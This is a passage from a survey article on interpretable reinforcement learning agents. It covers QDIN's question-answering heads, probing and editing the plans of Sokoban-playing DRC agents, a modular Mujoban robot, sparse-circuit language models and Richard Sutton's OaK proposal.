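Each head's design suits the kind of answer it produces. The reachability head produces a map, so it keeps fine spatial detail from an early layer, while the path head builds its answer one waypoint at a time. The heads train together, each on its own loss, with an extra penalty for contradictions, such as marking a goal as reachable in 10 steps but estimating its distance at 12. A program computes the correct answers from the environment's rules. It can do this exactly because the grids are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result.

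### Accurate answers and poor control

Zakershahrak trained the network in three ways on grids with obstacles and rare rewards. Query-only training used the questions, control-only training used reward learning, and mixed training used both. The score for reachability is the number of cells marked reachable in both the predicted and true maps, divided by the number marked reachable in either. If 10 cells are reachable and the head marks 10, of which 9 are right, the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

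| Training | Reachability overlap | Average distance error | Correct comparisons | Correct actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 43% | 0.31 |
| Control-only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 81% | 0.89 |
| Mixed | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 76% | 0.82 |

With query-only training, the network predicted almost exactly where the agent could go but was still bad at getting to the reward. Zakershahrak calls this a fundamental decoupling and concludes that accurate knowledge and good control need different internal representations. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the policy was never trained on reward, which partly explains the low return. The 0.72 for control-only training is also hard to interpret, because Zakershahrak doesn't explain how a reachability head produces answers without being trained on reachability.

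Mixed training gave the more informative result, and it suggests the opposite. One network reached 0.97 on reachability while losing 0.07 of the best return, so the two kinds of representation can evidently coexist with a modest loss in return.

The ablations removed one component at a time:

| Removed component | Reachability overlap | Distance error | Correct comparisons | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
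| Specialised heads | −0.18 | +5.1 | −15 points | −0.04 |
| Attention between question and state | −0.12 | +3.4 | −8 points | −0.02 |
| Several levels of image features | −0.07 | +2.2 | −5 points | −0.01 |
| Gradual move from easy to hard questions | −0.05 | +1.3 | −4 points | −0.01 |
| Penalty for contradictions | −0.03 | +0.8 | −2 points | +0.01 |

Specialised heads mattered most for the answers, which supports building a different module for each kind of question, but they add about 40% more parameters. On combinations of questions absent from training, such as which cells can be reached from both of two places, QDIN was right 73% of the time, compared with 41% for a network with a shared body and simple output layers.

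Return hardly changed in any of these ablations. Removing the specialised heads made the answers far worse but lost only 0.04 of the return. This suggests that the policy depends little on whatever makes the answers accurate.

### Does the policy use what the heads report?

Suppose a user asks a trained QDIN agent whether it can reach the charger, and the reachability head correctly answers yes, but the agent then drives into a dead end. The answer describes the grid but doesn't show whether the policy took the charger into account, because the policy and reachability heads are parallel branches of the network and neither receives the other's output.

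An accurate head can be irrelevant to the agent's choices. An exact route planner attached to a badly trained agent would answer every question about reachability correctly, but its answers wouldn't explain why the agent turned left. QDIN's heads share layers with the policy, so they may be more closely connected to it than the planner would be, but accuracy doesn't measure how closely. Query-only training comes close to the extreme case of excellent answers with a poor policy. Director's decoded goals have a clearer connection to the agent's choices, because the worker receives the goal that the picture shows.

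*Interpretable by Design* also trains the shared layers to answer the questions, so a correct answer may reflect knowledge that the agent would not have acquired by learning to act. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) avoided this by training agents to predict what they would observe in a 3D world, then asking questions about objects, colours and positions without letting errors in the answers change the agent. The answers therefore reflected what the agent had already encoded, but they did not show whether it used that information when acting. Probes, including those used to find plans in Sokoban agents, leave the same doubt.

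The information that researchers can read from a network is not always the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of the parts that represented the objects changed the network's answer, although a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing their activity no longer changed the answer. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found that whether readable information affects a network's output can depend on which output one examines. In a physics model with several heads, some validated read-outs had no effect on the head that predicts a particle's direction. To check QDIN, an engineer would therefore have to test the policy head itself.

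One way would be to alter the shared features until the reachability head's output for a goal changes from reachable to unreachable, and then see whether the policy stops moving toward that goal. Zakershahrak reports no such test. The test might also be hard to do well. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to shift a language model's internal state in the direction that a probe associated with a different answer. The experiment failed a preset check, and the researchers declared the result uninterpretable.

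A simpler solution is to make the policy's decisions pass through the readable part. *Prism* (2026) describes a board-game agent that assigns each position to one of a fixed set of concepts and chooses its move from that concept. When the researchers replaced the concept with another, the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Removing the agent's most common concept lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points, but removing one that appeared half as often lowered it by 48.2. The concepts clearly affect the moves, but to show that a person understands them, that person would have to predict which move follows when a concept is changed. Soligo and colleagues' interpretation supported this kind of prediction, since it implied that disabling a module would remove one axis of movement.

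### When a designed module does something else

A designer's label can be wrong even when a module lies directly on the path to the action. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) built networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They divided each network into groups with fixed roles. A controller received the input, each action had its own group, and two "latent" groups were meant to carry the agent's internal state. The task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

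The researchers planned their interventions in advance and carried them out on 240 trained networks. When they cut the direct connections from the controller to the action groups, so that its signals could reach them only through the latent groups, play fell to about the level of random moves. Removing the latent groups also lowered the return, in some networks severely. Taken alone, this would suggest that the latent groups were important.

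By contrast, cutting only the latent groups' outgoing connections barely changed most results and improved some networks. The latent groups mattered chiefly because they absorbed part of the controller's signal. Without them, too much of that signal reached the action groups. The latent groups absorbed signal more than they stored information, so an observer who trusted their label would have looked for stored information in the wrong place.

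Modules formed during training avoid this mistake because nobody names them until after the test, but they may have no clear role. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that pushing an image classifier's weights into clusters reduces accuracy and doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles. They instead made groups of neurons compete, so that only the most active group handled each image. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and related classes, such as breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

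### Beyond small grids

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either method in larger environments. For Soligo and colleagues' method, dividing up the task is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. A complex task may not divide as neatly as left–right and up–down, and an agent that learns from images has to extract the coordinates before it can separate them. Training took only 17% longer, and in their small networks the time to group the neurons grew in proportion to the number of connections.

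Large networks may also contain modules that cannot be found by grouping neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to impair performance on one task without harming another. In one type of network, no set of neurons allowed this, and their index of selective damage was 0.00. When they looked for separate directions in the neurons' combined activity, so that each function could involve every neuron, the index rose to between 0.37 and 0.47. Soligo and colleagues' algorithm assigns each neuron to one module, so it would miss this kind of division.

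In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models readable by removing connections. They trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could do a given task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which determined whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, had just nine connections.

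Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close its brackets wrongly, and it did. Neither of the 2025 experiments on agents made this kind of prediction about new inputs. However, sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

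The circuits also need more checking than their simplicity suggests. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on simple stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, completing sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. In other cases, a neuron detected questions in the extracted circuit but not in the full model. The replication attributes these problems to the search, which deletes everything outside the circuit and can therefore change what the remaining parts do. Soligo and colleagues' interventions are less exposed to this problem because they changed one module inside the complete network while it played the game.

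QDIN has a different problem, because someone must supply the correct answers for training. On a 32 × 32 grid, the largest that Zakershahrak used, a program can work out every reachable cell. Nobody has those answers for a robot in a real warehouse, and anyone who did could look them up directly. The only benefit of the heads would then be speed, since they answer most questions in under 10 milliseconds. Zakershahrak suggests replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities where actions have uncertain results. The agent would then need something like Ringstrom and Schrater's forecasts, and would have to learn them from experience that may not include the places a user asks about.

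## Sokoban solved by a modular agent and by a single network

In Sokoban, an agent often can't undo a wrong move, whereas on the small grids of those two experiments it can usually go back. The player is a warehouse worker who pushes boxes onto marked targets, one square at a time. The worker can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

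The levels that most reinforcement learning researchers use have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again and earns 10 for finishing the level. These rewards can mislead a greedy agent. Suppose a corridor has a target at its mouth with a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns 1 immediately, but the box then blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. The agent has to consider the far end before its first push, which is why researchers use Sokoban to test planning. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

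### Separate modules for seeing, planning and moving

*Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) uses Mujoban, which turns Sokoban levels into three-dimensional mazes in a physics simulator. A ball-shaped robot rolls through the maze and pushes boxes with its body. It is given its own position but sees only what is in front of its camera. Small pegs between the squares keep boxes from moving diagonally, and a box left slightly off-centre may later jam against one.

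The agent has a module for each part of the job:

| Module | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images and the robot's position | A 10 × 10 map of walls, targets, boxes and the robot | The correct map, from the simulator |
| Planner | The map | North, south, east, west or stay | The game's reward |
| Controller | The instruction, camera images and body sensors | Motor forces | +4 for completing an instruction, −5 for failing to do so within 120 steps |

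A separate classifier, which also learns from the simulator's correct answers, signals when the robot has completed an instruction. The robot must be near the centre of the right square, and any box it pushed must be near the centre of the next one. The planner issues another instruction only after this signal, so each instruction works like an option that lasts for many simulator steps. The planner's task is much like ordinary Sokoban. The planner is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and, despite its name, contains no search algorithm.

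Karkus and colleagues trained the controller first, on random instructions, then the planner and finally the perception module. They tested the agent on 512 new levels of each difficulty. Easy levels have one box, medium levels three and hard levels four.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modules learned | 90.2% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Correct map, learned planner and controller | 100% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
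| Expert instructions, learned controller | 100% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Single network, best of five versions on hard levels | 51.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Single network with a view from above | 100% | 51.0% | 27.9% |
| The same, with the correct map and rewards for reaching neighbouring squares | 100% | 88.7% | 77.0% |

The modular agent did far better than a single network with the same camera. But in the last row, a single network given the map and a reward for moving square by square came within five percentage points of the modular agent that had the correct map. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the knowledge that the designers built into the modules rather than from the division itself. They could give the same knowledge to an undivided agent. The comparison is imperfect because this network also had the view from above and used a different learning algorithm.

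Clear interfaces make it possible to replace one module at a time, as in the first three rows. Replacing the learned map with the correct one raised success on hard levels by 3.1 points, and then replacing the planner with an expert raised it by another 12.5. The planner was therefore a much larger source of failure than perception. The expert's success also shows that the instructions control the robot, since the controller had never trained with that expert. Replacing the planner in this way is close to the intervention that Director lacked.

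The planner also worked with a different body. Karkus and colleagues trained a new controller for a four-legged "ant" with eight joints and connected it to the planner they had trained with the ball. With the correct map, the ant solved 73.7% of hard levels, compared with 81.8% for the ball, though the ant had twice as much time and its maze was three times as large.

### Readable modules and the risk of a wrong division

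According to Karkus and colleagues, interpretable modules let researchers make better-informed design changes, and their own work gives some support for this. When they tested perception separately, an ordinary recurrent network could not learn to draw the map even from correct examples. The final module instead picks out the relevant image features for each square. They also found that rewarding the controller for stopping at the centre of a square had a large effect on the whole agent. In a single network, either problem might have appeared only as a low score. However, this is one team's experience with its own system, and the paper doesn't compare how long it takes to find faults with and without modules.

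Karkus and colleagues also warn that a wrong or overly detailed division can slow learning and may even prevent the agent from finding the best solution. A mild example is that the single network with the map learned to free boxes from walls and to push several at once, which the simulator's physics allows but Sokoban's rules don't. None of the planner's five instructions means "work this box away from the wall". That restriction does no harm in a puzzle that forbids the move, but in a real warehouse it could rule out the quickest method.

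They suggest making the modules as general as possible and training them together at the end. However, joint training could make the agent less transparent, because the planner and controller could adapt to each other until "north" no longer meant quite what its label implies. There is also no easy way to find the right division into modules automatically. In *Modularization of End-to-End Learning*, Melnik, Schilling and colleagues (2019) reached human-level scores on three Atari-style games with 10 to 15 minutes of play, but only after supplying a suitable division by hand.

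### A network that repeats its computation

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) tests whether an agent can learn to plan without a world model or a planning module. Its Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent plays ordinary Sokoban and sees the whole board. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. A ConvLSTM's memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board, and the network updates each square from its neighbours, using the same small filters everywhere.

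The main version has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move:

sₜ = f( f( f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ ), iₜ )

Here i is the encoded picture of the board, s is the memory and f is one pass through the three layers, called a tick. Every tick uses the same weights, so the network can repeat an operation to improve an unfinished result. After the third tick, a small output network turns the memory into move probabilities and a value estimate. An actor-critic method trains the whole agent using only the game's reward.

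After a billion steps, the recurrent network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%. I2A, which simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%, and two networks whose structure imitates planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%.

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it:

- **Generalisation:** With seven boxes instead of the four used in training, performance fell by 3.5%. The reported loss for I2A was 34%.
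- **Learning from little data:** After training on only 10,000 levels, success was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.
- **Use of extra time:** Making the agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised success on medium levels by about 5%.

The benefit from waiting is the strongest hint of planning among the three, because the board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the agent gets no new information. But learned rules of thumb might also give better answers when the network applies them more times. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out whether the agent has a plan.

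### Reading plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a DRC agent of their own. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. They then probed for two concepts at every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
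- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Neither appears on the board. They depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended.

The simplest probe reads the 32 numbers stored for one square in one layer. In the second layer, its F1 scores for box pushes were between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe detects, and 1 is perfect. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the picture of the board instead of the memory. Even with a 3 × 3 patch of squares as input, these control probes scored only about 0.4, while probes given the same patch of memory scored about 0.93. The network therefore computes this information itself, and a simple probe could not have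 derived it from the nearby squares.

The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when they are drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues tracked how these routes changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several routes grew at the same time. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. The agent then replaced this route with a longer one. The plans often contained small mistakes, mostly about the agent's own walking. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in some levels but not in others.

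They also built levels with the corridor trap described above. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but needed three extra steps to do the same for the longest. This is probably because, as the drawings show, the plan grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent abandons its greedy push once the plan reaches the entrance.

### Changing the plan

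To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its memory while it played. A probe has a direction w for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding that direction to the memory g of a square should make the network treat the square accordingly:

g′ = g + w

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" to squares along the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

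| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits were about as large as the real ones, so disturbing the memory doesn't by itself explain the result. Edits like the real ones also enabled the agent to solve some corridor levels that it otherwise failed without extra time. This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe alone, because the edits had the effects that the reading implied over whole episodes. However, the researchers built the levels to offer two clear routes, and the options in most Sokoban levels are less clear.

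Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on another DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, editing single steps of its plan at 24,000 points in difficult standard levels. Edits to box directions changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases, but edits to the agent's own direction did so in only 7.1%. Some edits failed because the agent resisted pushes that would have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The plan for the boxes clearly affects behaviour on hard levels, but the representation that the probe reads for the agent's own path appears to affect it less than the results on handmade levels suggested.

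The probes also explained a habit that would probably look like aimless wandering to someone who only watched the game. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes, and that it improved faster than usual during the circle. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to gain computing time.

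### From probes to the mechanism

A probe can give weight to numbers that are merely correlated with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore examined the memory directly. The memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 as path channels, which record where the boxes or the agent will go. If a box has to move down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on its first two squares and a "box right" channel on the next two.

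They then traced how the network's filters build a route:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets activate the path channels beside them.
2. Other filters extend the path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker filters let it turn.
3. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

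The second step contains part of a world model, since the filters encode which square a move leads to, though nobody trained the network to predict this.

The researchers also tested predictions from this account. When they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards. For the larger board, they had to replace the output network with a probe, because the original accepts only one board size.

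Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Edits to the channels succeeded in changing box movements in 86.3% of cases and the agent's own movements in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. Four more networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of filters. The account is still incomplete because 21 channels have no label.

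It also bears on a disagreement about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues compared the agent's method to a parallel search from both ends. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't explicitly search, because they had found no separate value for each competing plan. The later analysis found that the strength of a path partly acts as a value, since obstacles lower it and the stronger path wins. But this strength doesn't fall as a path gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which would be hard to explain if the agent simply compared the routes' total rewards.

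*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the findings on emergent planning into eight claims, including that the plan improves from tick to tick and that the agent can extend several partial plans at once. Researchers could check each claim in other agents.

### What each kind of reading cost

The two agents' scores are not comparable, because DRC sees the whole board and moves one square at a time, while Karkus and colleagues' robot has to map a maze through its camera and push boxes with its body. The resources the agents need and what people can read in them are easier to compare.

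Most of the work on the modular agent came before and during training. The designers had to choose the map and the instructions, write rewards for the controller, and obtain correct maps from a simulator. Each module took up to a week to train. This design let people read the map and the current instruction without further analysis, and engineers could replace either with a correct version to locate a fault.

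DRC needed no such preparation, since it learned from the game's reward alone. To interpret it later, researchers had to guess which concepts to look for, train probes and inspect the channels by hand. It helped that Guez and colleagues had, for performance, given the memory the same layout as the board, so the plan for a square is stored at or near that square. A plan may be much harder to find in a network without this layout. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of Sokoban network and early probing results from a small version of *Pac-Man*, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

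Karkus and colleagues tested what passes between modules, while the DRC studies changed individual parts of a plan inside one network. None of these studies tested whether people could use the maps, instructions or plans to predict what the agent would do.

The modular agent's planner is itself a variant of DRC that doesn't carry its memory from one move to the next. If the robot pushes a box into a dead end, an engineer can see whether the map was wrong or the planner gave a bad instruction, but not why the planner chose that instruction. Finding out why would take the kind of probing that Bush and colleagues did, and Karkus and colleagues report none. Probing the planner should at least be easier than probing a robot trained end to end, because the planner's input is a small map and its output is a single move.

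## OaK: a proposal to build options, models and planning into one agent

Karkus and colleagues chose their robot's modules by hand, while the DRC agent learned to plan without designed modules. An agent could also keep building its own modules as it runs. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has proposed such an agent, called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. Researchers have tested some of its parts in small mazes, but nobody has yet shown the whole design working at scale.

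### Mechanisms that exist separately

In one experiment, a New Caledonian crow used a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then used the stone to release food, although it had never encountered this combination of steps before. In *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2022) asked what an artificial agent would need in order to do the same. They identified three main mechanisms: reusable abstractions of actions and situations, intrinsic motivation, and mental simulation, which in an agent means using a world model. Researchers had already implemented all three, but in separate systems.

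Of the 50 papers on hierarchical agents that Eppe and colleagues surveyed, only nine used rewards for curiosity or for a diverse set of skills. Only one simulated the future at more than one level of the hierarchy. They give several reasons why the mechanisms are hard to combine:

- An upper-level model predicts what a skill will achieve, so its predictions go out of date while the skill is still changing.
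- An agent rewarded for prediction errors may seek out pure noise, such as static on a television. This is harder to prevent while the agent's high-level description of the world is still unstable.
- An upper level may need to know only that an object can be grasped, while a lower level needs its exact shape. Reward is a weak signal for learning which details each level needs.

For the first problem, they suggest learning in hindsight. The upper level would treat whatever the worker did as the intended result, so it could start learning before the worker was reliable.

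Director, also from 2022, narrowed the gap, but its world model predicts single steps. OaK would learn a separate forecast for each skill, covering the whole time the skill runs.

### From a doorway to a plan

Sutton presented OaK in talks in 2025. The abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent would repeat continually: construct a feature, set a subtask based on it, learn an option that solves the subtask, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. Sutton, Machado and colleagues had already tested the last four steps in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their simplest experiment can illustrate all five.

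The agent moves through a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. It starts in one room, and reaching a goal in the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A grey area lies between the start and the doorway, and each step in it gives a reward of −1. The best route goes around this area and takes 18 steps. With γ at 0.99, its return is 0.99¹⁷, or 0.843.

A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the agent's situation. Here there are 72 features, one for each cell. Each is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The researchers supplied these features, but an OaK agent would have to construct its own.

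The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, v(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s). The subtask for feature i is to collect as much ordinary reward as possible and then stop somewhere the feature is high. An option that stops in state s receives a stopping value:

zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

The bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the higher values that wᵢ takes over time. Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task and would add nothing. The option maximises its reward plus this stopping value:

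R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹ zᵢ(s_K)

K is the number of steps it runs. In the experiment, all the value weights start at zero and the doorway's bonus weight is 1, so stopping earns 1 in the doorway and 0 in any other cell. The safe route to the doorway takes 12 steps, so the subtask is worth 0.99¹¹, or 0.895, from the start.

To learn the option, the agent acts at random and trains an actor and a critic on the resulting experience. The option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. Because the agent can learn about one way of behaving while following another, it can train many options on the same experience.

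The option's model then makes two predictions for each state where the option might begin:

- **Accumulated reward:** r = expected value of [ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K ]
- **Resulting state:** n = expected value of [ γᴷ x(s_K) ], where x is the full list of features

The doorway option collects no reward between the start and the doorway, so r is 0. It takes 12 steps, so n contains 0.99¹², or 0.886, for the doorway and 0 for every other cell.

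To plan, the agent calculates r + v(n) for every option and every one-step move, then shifts its estimate of the state's value towards the highest result. Suppose it already values the doorway at 0.951, the correct figure for a place six steps from the goal. The option then gives the start a value of 0 + 0.886 × 0.951 = 0.843 in one calculation. A planner with only one-step moves would have to pass the value back through 12 cells.

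The order of steps in OaK, from subtasks to options and models, is older than OaK itself. Sutton and colleagues point out that the agent in Singh, Barto and Chentanez's playroom, which learned to make a toy monkey cry out, followed the same order. The newer idea is to keep the original reward in every subtask.

### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Many earlier subtasks leave out the task's own reward. In h-DQN, for example, the worker gets a reward of 1 for touching the key, whatever happens to the score on the way. In the two rooms, such a subtask might give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the doorway. The resulting option takes the shortest path, straight through the grey area.

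An accurate model of that option is little help to a planner. If the short cut takes eight steps, four of them in the grey area, the option's accumulated reward is about −3.9. The value of the start through this option is then about −3.0, compared with 0.843 for the detour. The planner would never choose the short cut there, but would still spend time evaluating it.

Sutton and colleagues compared a planner that used only single moves with one that also used the shortest-path option and one that also used the reward-respecting option. All three eventually found the best policy. Compared with single moves alone, the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while the shortest-path option made it slower. Adding an option raises the number of calculations per state from four to five, so the option has to be useful often enough to make up for the extra calculation.

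The size of the bonus determines how far the option respects the reward:

| Bonus weight | What the option does | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the grey area, but heads more for the goal in the second room | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Avoids the grey area on its way to the doorway | Fast |
| 10 | Behaves in between | Still an advantage |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path to the doorway | About the same as the shortest-path option |

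A larger experiment used a maze of four rooms with four doorways, where moves went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, then eigenoptions (which the agent derives from how the maze's cells connect), and finally option-critic's options. Option-critic also uses the task reward, but it learned its options poorly in much of the maze.

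Planning with single moves alone improved slowly at first but ended with a slightly higher estimated value for the starting state than any of the option methods. Sutton and colleagues warn that this may not be a real advantage. The figures are the planner's own estimates, and some exceeded the highest possible value.

The results support the choice of subtask, but they don't show that an agent would master a new maze sooner overall, because the comparison counts only planning calculations made after the agents had learned their options and models. In the two-room experiment, the agent used 50,000 random steps to learn the models, although about 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning. People also chose the doorways as subgoals, and every state had its own feature, so the tests didn't involve neural networks or the discovery of useful features.

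Keeping the reward also makes options harder to reuse. If someone removed the penalty from the grey area, the reward-respecting option would keep taking the detour until it had relearned, whereas the shortest-path option would already be right. An OaK agent would therefore have to update its options whenever the main reward changed.

### Learning without forgetting

The researchers ran the steps one after another in the experiments, but OaK would run them all in parallel throughout the agent's life. galtay, who attended Sutton's talk at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, recorded a longer list of parallel jobs that includes ranking the features, setting subtasks only for the best ones, and tracking how useful everything is so the agent can discard what it doesn't need.

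Sutton argues for continual learning because the world is far more complex than any agent, especially since it contains other agents. An agent's model will always be an approximation, so the agent should keep adapting to the part of the world it is in. But when a neural network trains on a single stream of experience, new learning can overwrite old knowledge. The network can also gradually lose its ability to learn.

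To address forgetting, Sutton proposes giving each weight in the network its own step size, or learning rate α. Suppose that, before scaling by the step size, an update would change two weights by 1, where one weight supports an old skill and the other a new skill. A shared step size of 0.1 would change both by 0.1. If the old skill's weight had a step size of 0.001 instead, it would change by only 0.001, while the new skill's weight would still change by 0.1. The agent would also learn the step sizes, roughly by checking whether earlier weight changes help it predict new experience.

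Common training methods such as RMSProp and Adam already scale the changes to each weight separately, but that may not be enough. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning agents should continue to learn after deployment, cites a 2024 finding that both methods adapted step sizes poorly in a simple continual task.

Sutton and his colleagues developed continual backprop to keep the network able to learn. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton explains that ordinary networks receive random weights only at the start. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and normal training then shows which are useful. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, doubts that engineers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model. He would train the network from scratch, because it has to learn its step sizes along with its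 knowledge.

Sutton acknowledges that much of OaK is still missing. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, described in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he named two unsolved problems: reliable continual learning and constructing new features from existing ones. The lack of continual learning was the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show. According to galtay, his slides at the 2025 conference rated the progress on each job, and one rating was "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

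His description of the rest of the field is less careful. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says that no agent has learned a model and then planned with it, though he allows that there may be an odd counterexample. MuZero is a clear one. Javed makes the narrower claim that no agent has planned with abstractions it discovered itself. This is more defensible, although Director's learned goals and the long movements that HWM searches over come close to contradicting it.

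### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced on 13 July 2026 that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to Cole (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's website describes algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data. Such algorithms would differ greatly from DQN, Rainbow and Director, which all train on recorded experience. Replaying old experience helps a network retain what it has learned, so an agent without replay depends even more on a solution to forgetting.

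According to Cole, Oak Lab eventually aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that could learn and plan while running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since holding that many parameters in memory would probably use more than that. He expects better hardware and algorithms to make it possible in five to ten years.

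As of December 2026, Oak Lab appears to have published its aims but no paper or experiment on a complete OaK agent, which is unsurprising for a company less than six months old. The maze experiments are therefore the main direct evidence for the design.

### LeCun's blueprint

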